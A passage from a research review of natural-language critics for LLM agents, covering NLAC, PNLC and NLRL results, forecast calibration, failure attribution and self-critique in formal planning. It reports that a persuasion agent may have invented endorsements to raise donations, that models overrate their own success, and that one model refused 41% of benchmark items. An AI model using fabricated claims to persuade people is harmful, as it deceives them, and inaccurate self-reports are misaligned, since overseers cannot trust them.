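The NLAC version that selects actions instead of refining them is a better test of refinement than PNLC's equivalent. It kept the learned text critic but sampled several actions and trained the agent on the one with the best critique. Refinement beat selection in retail by 13 points with the small model and five with the large one. In Twenty Questions, the differences were under two points. Refinement probably matters more in customer service because the right action, such as asking about further changes before submitting an order, may not be among those sampled.

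QwQ-32B trained with NLAC also beat GPT-5, which used ReAct prompting without additional training. GPT-5 succeeded in 44% of retail and 32% of airline scenarios, and won 30.2% of Twenty Questions games. But QwQ-32B trained with PPO also beat GPT-5 in both kinds of customer service, so most of the advantage there came from practice on similar scenarios, which both training methods provide.

### Why one-step mathematics showed no advantage

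NLAC was not the best method in mathematics with either model. With Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 56.2%, while Self-Distill, in which the model revises its answer after reading several of its own attempts, scored 57.1%. With QwQ-32B, PPO scored slightly higher than NLAC.

Hong and colleagues explain that the whole solution counts as one action. The task ends when the agent submits it, so the critic has no later events to forecast and only predicts whether the answer is correct. With a single action, the critic also can't help identify which step caused a failure. A forecast of later events can help in a customer-service conversation, which may contain a dozen sensible actions and one change to an order that makes the task fail.

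The mathematics critic could still find mistakes within a solution. In one problem, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile while the boss adds new ones, and the agent had to count the typing orders still possible after lunch. It first answered 256. According to the critique, the agent had allowed only two possibilities for each set of remaining letters, although a new letter could arrive at several points. The revised answer, 704, was correct. This correction is ordinary self-refinement and does not depend on NLAC's method of learning from successive steps.

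### The cost of training NLAC

Hong and colleagues trained on 64 graphics processors for up to 48 hours per benchmark, or up to about 3,000 processor-hours. They estimate that the version of NLAC that reuses old attempts needed as few as one-ninth as many new attempts as PPO or GRPO on τ-bench. NLAC can also learn from groups of failed attempts that many other methods discard. NLRL and Self-Distill needed five times as many attempts per update as the standard version of NLAC.

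Fewer attempts do not necessarily mean less computation. For each recorded step, NLAC must also generate a forecast, a target critique, a critique of a new action and a refinement, and QwQ-32B needs extra text to rewrite its reasoning. Hong and colleagues do not break down the total training time by method.

The length of training could also have favoured NLAC. All the methods trained for the same number of updates, and Hong and colleagues stopped before NLAC's eventual collapse became noticeable. If another method was still improving at that point, the comparison would understate how well it could perform with more training.

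### NLRL's results on small games

Feng and colleagues tested NLRL on much simpler tasks. In two mazes, they used GPT-4o mini without training and measured the average reward from 30 starting positions. All the rewards were negative, so averages closer to zero are better. When the model evaluated each move before choosing, the average rose from −27.3 to −18.3 in one maze but fell from −27.1 to −33.6 in the other, though the uncertainty around the last figure was large (±14.4). When the model also read eight simulated continuations of three moves each, the averages improved in both mazes, to −11.2 and −12.2.

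For Breakthrough, Feng and colleagues trained a critic with 8 billion parameters on continuations played by a strong search program. They then tested whether it could identify the winning side in positions where one side won a sufficiently high share of simulated games. The trained critic was right more than 85% of the time. The best untrained model was right 61% of the time, not far above chance, and the 70-billion-parameter model that wrote the training texts also did worse than the trained critic. Accuracy rose as the number of training positions increased from 400 to 45,000. These results are good evidence that a critic can learn from text targets, but the researchers did not test whether its evaluations helped an agent win.

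In the tests on noughts and crosses, the NLRL agent's win rate against an opponent that moved at random rose from about 40% to 90%, higher than the same model achieved with PPO. But unlike the PPO agent, the NLRL agent also had a 70-billion-parameter model to summarise games and choose among moves, and it played five extra games from each position and move.

Feng and colleagues then transferred the system, almost unchanged, to FrozenLake, a game in which a player crosses a small grid without falling into holes. NLRL learned faster and more steadily than RAGEN, which trains the agent's reasoning with numerical returns, on both ordinary and slippery ice. RAGEN's written reasoning also deteriorated during training, with late examples such as "Forbid the goal and go left then up." Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested mainly small problems and that NLRL is much slower than conventional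 reinforcement learning with small networks.

### Text, numbers and simulated people

None of these experiments isolates the value of training on text instead of numbers. NLAC differs from PPO both in the form of the critic's judgement and in how the agent learns from it. The NLAC agent imitates refined actions, whereas PPO makes actions more or less likely according to a numerical estimate. A direct test could use NLAC's selection version and change only the critic. One critic would rank the sampled actions by a learned number and the other by a learned critique, with the same records and final training step. If both agents performed equally well, the benefit of text would come from guiding refinement rather than from better judgements.

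Another problem is that GPT-3.5 simulated the donor in both PNLC's training records and its tests, so the critic could have learned how GPT-3.5 behaves when prompted to be sceptical. For example, if the model tends to become less sceptical when someone mentions transparency, a plan built around transparency will raise more money in the test, whether or not it would persuade a person. The same model also played NLAC's customers in training and testing, even in the airline scenarios, where the subject of the conversation changed. A test with a different simulator would reveal some of these learned quirks, and a trial with people would be better still.

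### Results from 2026

No independent replication of PNLC or NLAC appears to have been published by late 2026. Hong and colleagues did not compare NLAC with PNLC. They had not released NLAC's code with their paper, though they planned to. Feng and colleagues did release their code.

In a 2026 paper, Li and colleagues argue that a fixed critic becomes less useful as training changes the agent's mistakes. PNLC avoids this problem because it never retrains its agent. But a model newer than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, would probably make different mistakes from those in GPT-3.5's records. Hong and colleagues do not report testing the same critic with a different agent.

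Critique and refinement have done well in formal planning, where a program can execute a plan and check whether it reaches the required end state. *Framing Goal-Directed Reasoning with Critique-Centric Refinement for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026) trained a model to write such plans and then allowed up to three rounds of critique and revision. The model solved an average of 90.83% of problems across eight domains, including stacking blocks and organising deliveries, with results ranging from 80% to 98.33%. This success does not confirm PNLC's forecasts, because the goals in these problems are conditions that the plan must satisfy rather than imagined outcomes for a critic to score.

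### The risk of better persuasion

In the donation task, PNLC raised about 61% more than ReAct from the simulated sceptics, but a high score on this task is itself a reason for concern. Hong and colleagues warn that superhuman persuasion could have harmful uses, and they acknowledge that PNLC has no mechanism to prevent or reduce the harm. Someone running a fraud could build the same kind of critic from records of past victims, without access to the language model's parameters.

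The test also did not measure honesty. In the published example, the revised plan was to share accountability reports or third-party endorsements, but the background information in the published prompts includes neither. The agent might have drawn on real ones from its training data, or it might have made them up. The only measure was the amount donated, so donations won with a false endorsement would have counted the same as any others.

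## How accurate the critic's forecasts are

To test a critic apart from the rest of the system, researchers have to compare its judgements with what actually happened.

### Ranking, calibration and diagnosis

If an agent just has to pick one of several drafts, its critic only needs to rank good actions above bad ones. The PNLC agent reads the critic's probabilities to decide whether to rewrite, so those probabilities should also be calibrated. A critic that gives advice in words, as NLAC's does, has to identify the true cause of a likely failure, or the agent will fix the wrong thing.

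The usual measure of ranking is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen successful attempt has a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

To find the *calibration error*, researchers sort the forecasts into groups, such as those between 0.5 and 0.6, and measure the gap in each group between the average forecast and the share of successes. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group. *Explained variance* is the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts account for, usually calculated as

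EV = 1 − Var(outcome − forecast) / Var(outcome)

It is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for a critic that always gives the same number. The table applies these measures to invented forecasts for five appeals, two of which led to a donation.

| | Outcome | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal 1 | Donation | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Appeal 2 | Donation | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Appeal 3 | Refusal | 0.8 | 0.4 |
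| Appeal 4 | Refusal | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Appeal 5 | Refusal | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| **AUROC** | | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| **Calibration error** | | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| **Explained variance** | | 0.19 | 0.00 |

Critic A ranks the appeals perfectly but gives 0.8 to three that all failed, so its calibration error is 2/5 × 0.1 + 3/5 × 0.8 = 0.52. Critic B gives every appeal 0.4, which is perfectly calibrated because two of the five succeeded, but doesn't help anyone choose between them. Critic B also has a better *Brier score*, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, at 0.24 against 0.39 (lower is better). Critic A is still more useful, because anyone with a record of past results could learn to read its 0.9 as a yes and its 0.8 as a no. Rescaling can't make Critic B's forecasts useful in this way, since they are all the same.

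A high AUROC can also mislead. Suppose a critic recognises stubborn donors and gives every appeal to the same donor the same score. It will rank attempts well across many donors, but its scores won't help the agent choose what to say to any one of them. An agent revising a plan needs the critic to compare two actions in the same situation, and few published tests measure how well it does this.

### What NLAC's critiques predict

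Hong and colleagues tested NLAC's critic on 100 customer-service attempts that were not in its training data. The critic was a version of QwQ-32B trained on 1,280 retail attempts. Its critiques are text, so a separate language model turned each one into a probability of success. The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in results these probabilities explained.

| Critic | Retail | Airline |
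|---|---|---|
| Untrained text critic | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| NLAC's text critic | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Numerical critic | 0.41 | 0.28 |

Training nearly doubled the explained variance, even for airline customers, who were not covered in training. This is good evidence that the critic learned something about eventual outcomes from single steps. But the numerical critic, which learned to predict the final score from the same retail attempts, did better in retail and about equally well in airline, so writing forecasts as text did not make them more accurate. Hong and colleagues point out that the numerical critic was trained on exactly the quantity being measured, and argue that text's advantage is that it helps the agent improve its action.

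A score of 0.33 is better than it looks, because some of the variation in outcomes is luck. If every attempt had a true 50% chance of success, a perfect critic would forecast 0.5 each time and explain none of the variation. It is therefore more sensible to compare the score with the numerical critic's 0.41 than with 1. With 100 independent attempts, the standard error on 0.33 is roughly 0.08, as large as the gap between the two trained critics in retail, so that gap could be due to chance.

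The test also measures both the critic and the model that converts its critiques into probabilities. If a critique forecasts that the customer will ask for a second change and the system will refuse it, one model might convert this to a 10% chance of success and another to 40%. Such differences would change the explained variance even though the critiques were the same. A converter that also read the conversation could use it to predict the outcome, making a poor critique look informative. The gain over the untrained critic is more reliable than the absolute figures, provided the same converter was used for both critics, although training may also have made the critiques more explicit and so easier to convert. A useful control would be to give the converter the conversation without a critique.

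The test also doesn't check the rest of the critique. A critic could correctly predict that an attempt will fail but give the wrong reason.

### The missing calibration test for PNLC

Hong and colleagues describe PNLC's scores as likelihoods but do not report testing whether they are calibrated. Records of the agent in normal use could not be used to test this, because the agent often abandons the draft that the critic scored. In the donation example, the donor's next reply would be evidence about the revised plan rather than the draft that scored 0.58 for an unconvinced donor.

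A proper test would have the agent carry out its drafts:

1. Stop new simulated conversations at random turns. The agent drafts a thought and the critic scores four futures as usual.
2. Hide the scores from the agent, which acts on its draft and finishes the conversation without the critic.
3. Ask people who haven't seen the scores to judge whether each future came true, using a rule fixed in advance for what counts.
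4. Group the scores and compare the average in each group with the share of futures that came true.

Stopping at 250 turns would produce 1,000 scores, four per turn. If 100 of these were close to 0.58, the margin of error on the observed share would be about ten percentage points, or somewhat more because the four futures from one turn are related. The sample would be large enough to reveal a large error. The researchers should report good and bad outcomes separately, since PNLC's training probably exaggerates the bad ones.

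Simulated donors would allow a stronger test of whether the critic can tell which of two drafts is better, the comparison the agent most needs. Researchers could replay the same turn 50 times with each draft and see whether the one with the higher donation score led to a donation more often.

### Predicting the result of the next action

Other researchers have tested related forecasting abilities in much more detail. NLAC's critic and simulators such as SPIRAL's both rely on the most basic of these, predicting what a single action will do. In *GlobeBench*, Saban, Bannur and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 1,632 logs from software, business tools, games, science and dialogue. Each log ended with an action, and the model had to predict the environment's response. The researchers ran the actions to get the right answers.

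OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the most accurate at 49.6%, followed by Grok 4.6 at 28.1%. Every model failed on 631 of the items. Average accuracy was 43.5% when the action changed nothing, about 27% when it changed only the things named in it, and 5.1% when it also changed something else. In one game, Qwen 3.8 Max wrongly predicted that the next attempt to craft an item would succeed, although earlier turns had used up the crafting quota. A critic that made this mistake in customer service would miss the problem in the kettle order, where an earlier change blocks a later one.

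These scores understate how well models can make the forecasts most critics need. Forecasting that a donor will stay unconvinced takes much less precision than this test, in which a single wrong value makes the whole answer wrong. Nearly all the items in the hardest group are long artificial audits, including one in which the model had to track a hidden number through 49 changes over 720 turns. The scores also count refusals as failures, and Claude Opus 5.5 came third despite refusing 41% of the items.

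But each item covers only one step, and errors can build up over a longer forecast. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes checking for this by measuring what share of the attempts that succeed in a simulated world also succeed in the real one. The share stays high in structured environments but drops in open-ended ones, which are closer to the case of a sceptical donor, unless something extra ties the simulation to reality.

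### Predicting whether the agent will finish its task

An agent that can't foresee every step might still know whether it is likely to succeed. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues tested this in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), using 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult changes to real software. A second copy of each model estimated the chance of success, either before the attempt or after reading the finished code. It could explore the files but not run the tests.

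| Model | Actual success | Average forecast after the attempt | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models were badly overconfident and ranked the attempts only a little better than chance. Every model's AUROC was lower after it saw the finished code, though 100 tasks are too few to establish that the decline is real. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code reassures the reviewer. In one case, the reviewer gave a small, sensible-looking change an 85% chance of success, but the change failed. A reviewer told to look for bugs gave it 25% because it noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new information.

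The instruction to look for bugs reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. For GPT, however, it lowered the forecasts for good and bad code almost equally. Rescaling the original forecasts instead reduced the calibration error to 0.01. Since those forecasts barely separated good code from bad, the rescaled ones must have been close to 35% for almost every task, which makes them about as useful as Critic B's.

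Forecasts during the attempt were no more helpful. Claude's average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% at the one-quarter point to 17% at the three-quarter point, but it fell for successful attempts as well as failed ones. An agent that gave up when its confidence dropped would have abandoned many attempts that went on to succeed.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found the same overconfidence on a larger set of 1,140 short programming tasks, where every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. Newer Claude models overestimated less, while the GPT and Llama families showed no trend. Newer models have appeared since both studies, so the size of the error may have changed.

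Training can improve such forecasts. Hathidara (*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to state at each step how confident it was that the whole attempt would succeed, with a higher reward for confidence closer to the real outcome. On recorded attempts, AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.68 in ALFWorld, from 0.58 to 0.72 in TextWorld (another text game) and from 0.46 to 0.85 in WebShop. But a formula that used only the step number and output length reached an AUROC of 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, presumably because failed attempts tend to run longer. Some skill remained after Hathidara removed the effect of these two factors, most clearly in WebShop.

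When the agent played ALFWorld live, four versions of the training reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this reduction came from learning that success was rare. Average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the roughly 6% of all steps that belonged to successful attempts. Ranking improved less, with AUROC over the first three steps rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79.

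Hathidara then compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, with no reliable improvement. The agent had learned which tasks it would probably fail, but not which of its attempts at a task were going badly. At most 20 tasks had both kinds of outcome, too few to rule out a modest gain, and in TextWorld the trained agent did get better at this in the first few steps. Still, a critic with this limitation could help decide when to hand a hopeless task over to a person, but would be less useful for revising plans, which requires knowing that one plan is better than another for the same task.

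### Finding the step that went wrong

A critic that explains a likely failure also has to identify its cause. Researchers have mostly studied this in hindsight, by giving a model the log of a failed attempt and asking for the earliest step that made it fail. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the standard benchmark, Who&When, which contains logs of failed attempts by teams of language-model agents.

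Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on this benchmark in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. GPT-5.6 Terra did best on short logs, which averaged nine steps, finding the right step 52.4% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 did best on longer logs, which averaged 29 steps, with 39.3%. Naming the agent responsible was easier. Claude Opus 5 did so in 82.1% of the longer logs but found the step in only 35.7%. The percentages imply a test set of just 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so small differences between models mean little. Results on TraceElephant, a newer benchmark, are no better. *ReCast* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Luna, checking one step at a time, found the mistake in 29.4% of 85 logs from one agent system and 15.9% of 90 from another.

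Models may have more information than their answers show. Qwen2.5-7B found the step marked as the mistake in at most 14.3% of the short logs, whichever prompt it received. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activations found the step in 47.6%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model has the information but fails to express it. But the classifier was trained on logs with known answers, so it could also have learned where the marked mistakes tend to occur.

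*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) shows that a high score on planted errors can come from spotting signs of the planting. It examined Who&When Pro, a benchmark whose makers planted one error in each run. In the two agent systems that record their reasoning, a classifier that read each step's reasoning separately found the planted error in 95% to 100% of runs. In one of these systems, always choosing the last step with written reasoning worked 99.7% of the time, because the planting process left no reasoning after the error. GPT-4.1, which had to diagnose the error from the log, was right 58.8% of the time. Natural failures avoid this problem, but their correct answers are less certain. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that labels for the decisive step are often ambiguous, because identifying it may require substantial expertise in the subject.

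A step can contain a mistake without causing the run to fail. *VERSE* (2026) reports that only 35.7% of the faults planted in successful runs made the run fail. The share ranged from 0.4% for cutting the context short to 99.2% for duplicating a loop of retries. Among 1,354 runs that failed because of a planted fault, the diagnosing model identified the kind of fault far more reliably than its location. The model's confidence helped predict whether its diagnosis was right, with a calibration error of 0.162 and 95% accuracy on the most confident 45% of diagnoses.

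Knowing the kind of failure may be enough for some revisions. A persuader who learns that the appeal ignored the donor's doubt can address that doubt without knowing which sentence caused the failure. In the kettle order, however, the agent has to identify which command to delay. A critic's task is also harder than that of the models in these tests, which were given the whole log of an attempt known to have failed.

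### When the agent hears the forecast

Most of these tests compare a forecast with an attempt that the forecast did not influence, although a critic's forecast is supposed to influence the attempt. If a warning leads the agent to a better plan, the predicted failure never happens, and naive scoring would count the warning as an error. Accuracy on first drafts is also weak evidence of accuracy on the rewritten plans, which may be unlike anything in the critic's training data.

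How much an accurate forecast helps depends on what the agent does with it. Suppose that 60 of an agent's 100 drafts would succeed. The critic correctly flags 30 of the 40 bad drafts and wrongly flags 12 of the good ones, so it is right about 78 of the 100. The agent rewrites every flagged draft. If this fixes 15 bad drafts and spoils 8 good ones, successes rise to 67. If it fixes only 6 and spoils the same 8, they fall to 58, although the critic was just as accurate. In at least one trial, an accurate critic did lower the agent's success rate.

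## Self-criticism on plans that can be checked exactly

In formal planning, a program can check exactly whether a critic's verdict on a plan is correct. A verdict on an appeal to a donor is harder to check, because the outcome doesn't reliably show how good the appeal was. Each planning problem specifies the starting state, the goal and the available actions, including the conditions each action requires (its *preconditions*) and the changes it makes. A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when it is carried out and the final state meets the goal.

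In Blocksworld, the usual test, a hand rearranges blocks on a table. It can hold one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose A and B are on the table, C is on A, and the goal is to have A on B. A valid plan is to lift C off A, put C on the table, pick up A and stack it on B. If the plan leaves out putting C down, picking up A fails because the hand is still holding C. The program VAL finds such errors in plans for problems written in PDDL, a standard language for planning. It accepts a plan if and only if the plan is valid.

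### GPT-4 as its own judge

Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, tested GPT-4 on 100 Blocksworld problems. GPT-4 wrote a plan, then judged it under a separate prompt and explained any faults. If it rejected the plan, it tried again with this feedback, for up to 15 rounds. It solved 40 problems with a single plan, 55 with self-criticism and 88 when the plan validator VAL supplied the verdicts and feedback. The extra attempts alone could explain some of the rise from 40 to 55.

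GPT-4 was a lenient judge. Of the 100 final plans, 55 were valid and it approved 54 of them, but it also approved 38 of the 45 invalid ones. About 41% of the plans it approved were therefore invalid. The rate of 38 out of 45 overstates how often GPT-4 accepts invalid plans in general, because the loop stopped at the first approval and the count leaves out any invalid plans it had rejected earlier.

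Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, separated self-criticism into three jobs: deciding whether an answer is correct, writing a critique of it, and using the critique to write a better answer. They tested GPT-4 on the Game of 24, graph colouring, Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld. Graph colouring means colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points match. Mystery Blocksworld disguises Blocksworld problems with misleading names, so that an action called "succumb" might require "pain". The table shows how many of 100 problems GPT-4 solved with each method.

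| Method | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| Self-criticism | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Sound verifier, verdict only | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Sound verifier, names the first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Up to 15 fresh guesses, sound verifier | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| Up to 25 fresh guesses, sound verifier | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |

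For the fresh guesses, GPT-4 received the same prompt each time, with no record of its earlier attempts, until the verifier accepted an answer.

Self-criticism lowered the score in three of the four tasks. Stechly and colleagues also measured how often GPT-4 misjudged a proposed answer:

| Task | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% | 95.8% |
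| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97.1% |

As a critic, GPT-4 rejected almost every solution in graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld. Its accuracy on Mystery Blocksworld was 79.6%, barely above the 79.4% that a critic would have scored by rejecting every plan. These rejections explain the collapse in graph colouring. GPT-4 got 16 colourings right at the first attempt, but at this error rate it would accept fewer than one of them. It then replaced the correct colourings it had rejected with new ones that were usually wrong.

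In Blocksworld, the more serious error was accepting wrong plans. The rate was 18.6%, well below the 84% in the earlier study, but the risk builds up over several rounds. If GPT-4 wrote four bad plans in a row and each had an independent 18.6% chance of approval, the chance that at least one would be approved is 56%.

The critiques were unreliable. In graph colouring, GPT-4 cited connections that did not exist and often missed the real conflict. In the planning tasks, it made false claims about which preconditions held. In the Game of 24, its verdicts sometimes contradicted its own arithmetic. For proposed expressions that equalled 24, it calculated 24 for 81.6% but judged only 79.1% correct.

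Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of feedback matters little and that most of the benefit comes from many guesses and a sound verifier. Their results support this in three tasks, but in Blocksworld, naming the first error raised the score from 60 to 87, a gap of more than four standard errors, while even 25 fresh guesses reached only 72. The 2023 study found a smaller gap on 50 problems, with 74% when the model was given only the verdict and 86% when it was given the first error. A precise correction probably helps only when the model understands the task well enough to act on it.

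Repeated guessing also has limits, as 15 guesses per puzzle solved only 28 of the 100 Game of 24 puzzles. If every guess had had a 5% chance of being right on every puzzle, about 54 would have been solved. GPT-4's chance per guess must therefore have been well below 5% on many of the puzzles.

### Answers that got worse after review

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found similar declines outside planning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after it reviewed its answers once, and to 89.0% after a second review. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review. The wrong options in that test often seem relevant to the question, so a prompt to look for problems can push the model towards one of them.

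Huang and colleagues attribute the gains that earlier studies reported from self-correction to the design of the experiments. Some of these studies, including the Reflexion study, used the known correct answer to decide when to stop, so the model could not change a correct answer to a wrong one. Under this rule, GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA rose to 89.7%. But Stechly and colleagues point out that the same rule lets a model solve any multiple-choice question by not repeating an option.

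In the Self-Refine study, self-correction raised the score on one writing task from 44.0 to 67.0, but the feedback prompt contained instructions missing from the first prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 before self-correction and 75.1 after it.

Other studies gave self-correction more computation than the method they compared it with. On GSM8K, with nine responses each, a debate among copies of GPT-3.5 reached 83.0% accuracy and a majority vote among independent answers reached 88.2%.

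### The case for outside verifiers

People often hope self-criticism will work because, according to complexity theory, checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. To check a graph colouring, a program only has to look at each connection once, whereas finding a colouring may require a long search. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) argues that we can infer little about language models from this fact about algorithms. On this view, a model reconstructs likely text from its training data, which Kambhampati calls *approximate retrieval*, and a retrieved verdict need not be any more reliable than a retrieved plan.

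*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) also argues that there is no reason to expect a model's critiques to be even roughly relevant unless the model has been trained on corrections as well as correct answers.

LLM-Modulo, an alternative to self-criticism, uses the language model mainly to propose plans, which a group of critics then tests. *Hard critics* check matters such as preconditions, timing and budgets, using sound programs such as VAL. *Soft critics* assess style or preferences and may themselves be language models. A controller combines the critics' objections into the next prompt, and the system returns a plan only when every hard critic accepts it.

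With VAL as the critic, this method solved 82% of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds and 70% of problems in Logistics, where trucks and planes deliver packages. It solved only about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld. A sound verifier rejects wrong plans, but the method still fails if the model never proposes a correct one.

The guarantee also covers only what the formal description includes. If the description of a delivery problem omits a road closure, VAL will approve a route along that road. Translating plans into a formal language creates a similar risk. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), language models translated plans into formal models for a program to check. The verdicts were right 95.9% of the time with GPT-5 as the translator and about 52% with GPT-4o. But some of GPT-5's translations passed the check without fully capturing what the original plan meant.

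### Tasks without a verifier

Many tasks have no sound verifier. For example, no program can certify that an appeal will persuade a donor, because a donor's reaction doesn't follow rules that could be written in PDDL. LLM-Modulo allows a language model to judge such matters as a soft critic, but then it offers no guarantee.

Kambhampati answers that a bad critic is hardest to expose in these tasks. When nobody can establish whether an essay has improved, a language model can easily pass for a good judge. This is a fair warning about experiments in which one model scores another's writing. It applies less to the donation task, where the amount raised measures the result exactly, even though nobody can verify the plan in advance.

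### Better instructions for the critic

Another reply is that the early experiments asked for criticism in the wrong way. In *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) blame Huang and colleagues' use of wording such as "find problems", which implies that the answer is wrong, and their use of a nonzero *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words.

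Liu and colleagues set the temperature to zero and compared prompts on six sets of questions. With the original wording, GPT-4's average accuracy fell from 89.1% to 80.5%. With neutral wording, it rose to 89.7%, and three other models gained about one point each. Neutral wording thus prevented most of the decline but produced little improvement. Temperature can't fully explain the declines, since Huang and colleagues also found them in two models run at zero.

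The gains in planning were much larger. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, had models from 2024 criticise and rewrite their own plans up to ten times. The critic was instructed to take each action in turn, look up its preconditions, check whether they held and write out the resulting state, much as VAL does.

On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, self-criticism raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 49.8% to 85.5%. When the model judged each plan five times and took a majority vote, it reached 89.3%, close to the 91.5% it achieved with feedback from a sound verifier. Its score on Logistics rose from 60.7% to 93.2% with self-criticism. On Blocksworld, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model, improved only modestly on Logistics and not at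 all on Blocksworld.

Bohnet and colleagues then removed parts of the critic's prompt and tested each version on 1,000 Blocksworld problems with up to seven blocks. About 56% of the first plans were correct in every version.

| Critic's instructions | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full instructions, with worked examples and five votes | 84.6% |
| Full instructions, with worked examples | 79.7% |
| Full instructions, no worked examples | 79.5% |
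| Without the rules of Blocksworld | 74.4% |
| Also without the three steps for checking an action | 64.0% |
| Also without the instruction to verify each action | 57.5% |

Self-criticism added less than two points with the weakest prompt, which contained only an instruction to verify the plan by reasoning step by step. This helps explain the results from 2023. In that study, the researchers gave GPT-4 the rules of Blocksworld but did not specify what form its feedback should take, and they listed step-by-step prompting as future work. The two studies also used different models and different numbers of example plans, so the prompt may not account for the whole difference.

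This evidence weakens the claim that a model cannot usefully check its own plans. The critic had no information that the planner lacked, yet it improved the plans by working through consequences that the planner had apparently skipped. The critic still wasn't sound, because it sometimes accepted wrong plans. This remained its most common error, and it rarely rejected a correct plan.

### Planning without a separate check

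A third group of replies is based on methods that plan well in a single attempt. Sel, Jia and Jin (2025), in *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them*, wrote prompts with examples of a search that takes wrong turns and goes back. The examples also restate the current position at intervals, so the model doesn't have to reconstruct it from a long list of moves. With GPT-4, this method matched LLM-Modulo on Blocksworld, at 82%, and beat it on Logistics, 80% to 70%. It used about a third as many tokens as LLM-Modulo on Blocksworld and an even smaller fraction on Logistics.

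Some comparisons with other models look unfair to LLM-Modulo. With Claude, LLM-Modulo solved 19% of Blocksworld problems, while ordinary step-by-step prompting solved 43%. A loop with a verifier that accepts every valid plan should do at least as well as a single answer to the same prompt, so probably either the two methods used different prompts or LLM-Modulo did not handle Claude's output well.

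The two methods also fail in different ways, even when their scores are equal. LLM-Modulo reports that it has found no plan, while the single-prompt method can return an invalid plan that looks like any other. This difference matters when an agent is about to spend money or move a patient.

### Which early failures persist

*Reasoning models*, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, made the original Blocksworld test easy. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) found in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of 600 problems with three to five blocks. It solved 52.8% of the Mystery versions and 37.3% when random strings replaced the names. It solved 23.6% of 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 steps. A conventional planning program solved all 600 of the smaller problems, disguised or not, in about an eighth of a second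 each.

The researchers also gave o1-preview 100 problems with impossible goals. It recognised 27 as impossible, returned an empty plan for 19 and wrote a full plan for the other 54. When the problems used random names, it recognised only 16% of the impossible ones and wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. These tests measure planning rather than self-criticism, but a critic that cannot recognise an impossible goal will keep returning plans for revision when the agent should stop.

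In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (October 2026), Miró López-Feliu and colleagues tested critics in agents that act one step at a time. Before each action, a second call to the same model could reject it and give a reason. The researchers deliberately chose four models without long reasoning, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The tasks ranged from Blocksworld to assigning hospital beds, and any impossible action ended the attempt.

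This critic did not improve any model's success rate over plain ReAct. GPT-4o's rate fell from 40% to 35%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's stayed at 32.5%. With only 40 solvable tasks, differences of this size could be due to chance. Impossible actions ended 67% of attempts at solvable tasks without the critic and 66% with it. The share of attempts that ran out of steps rose from 0.6% to 15%, because each rejection used up a step.

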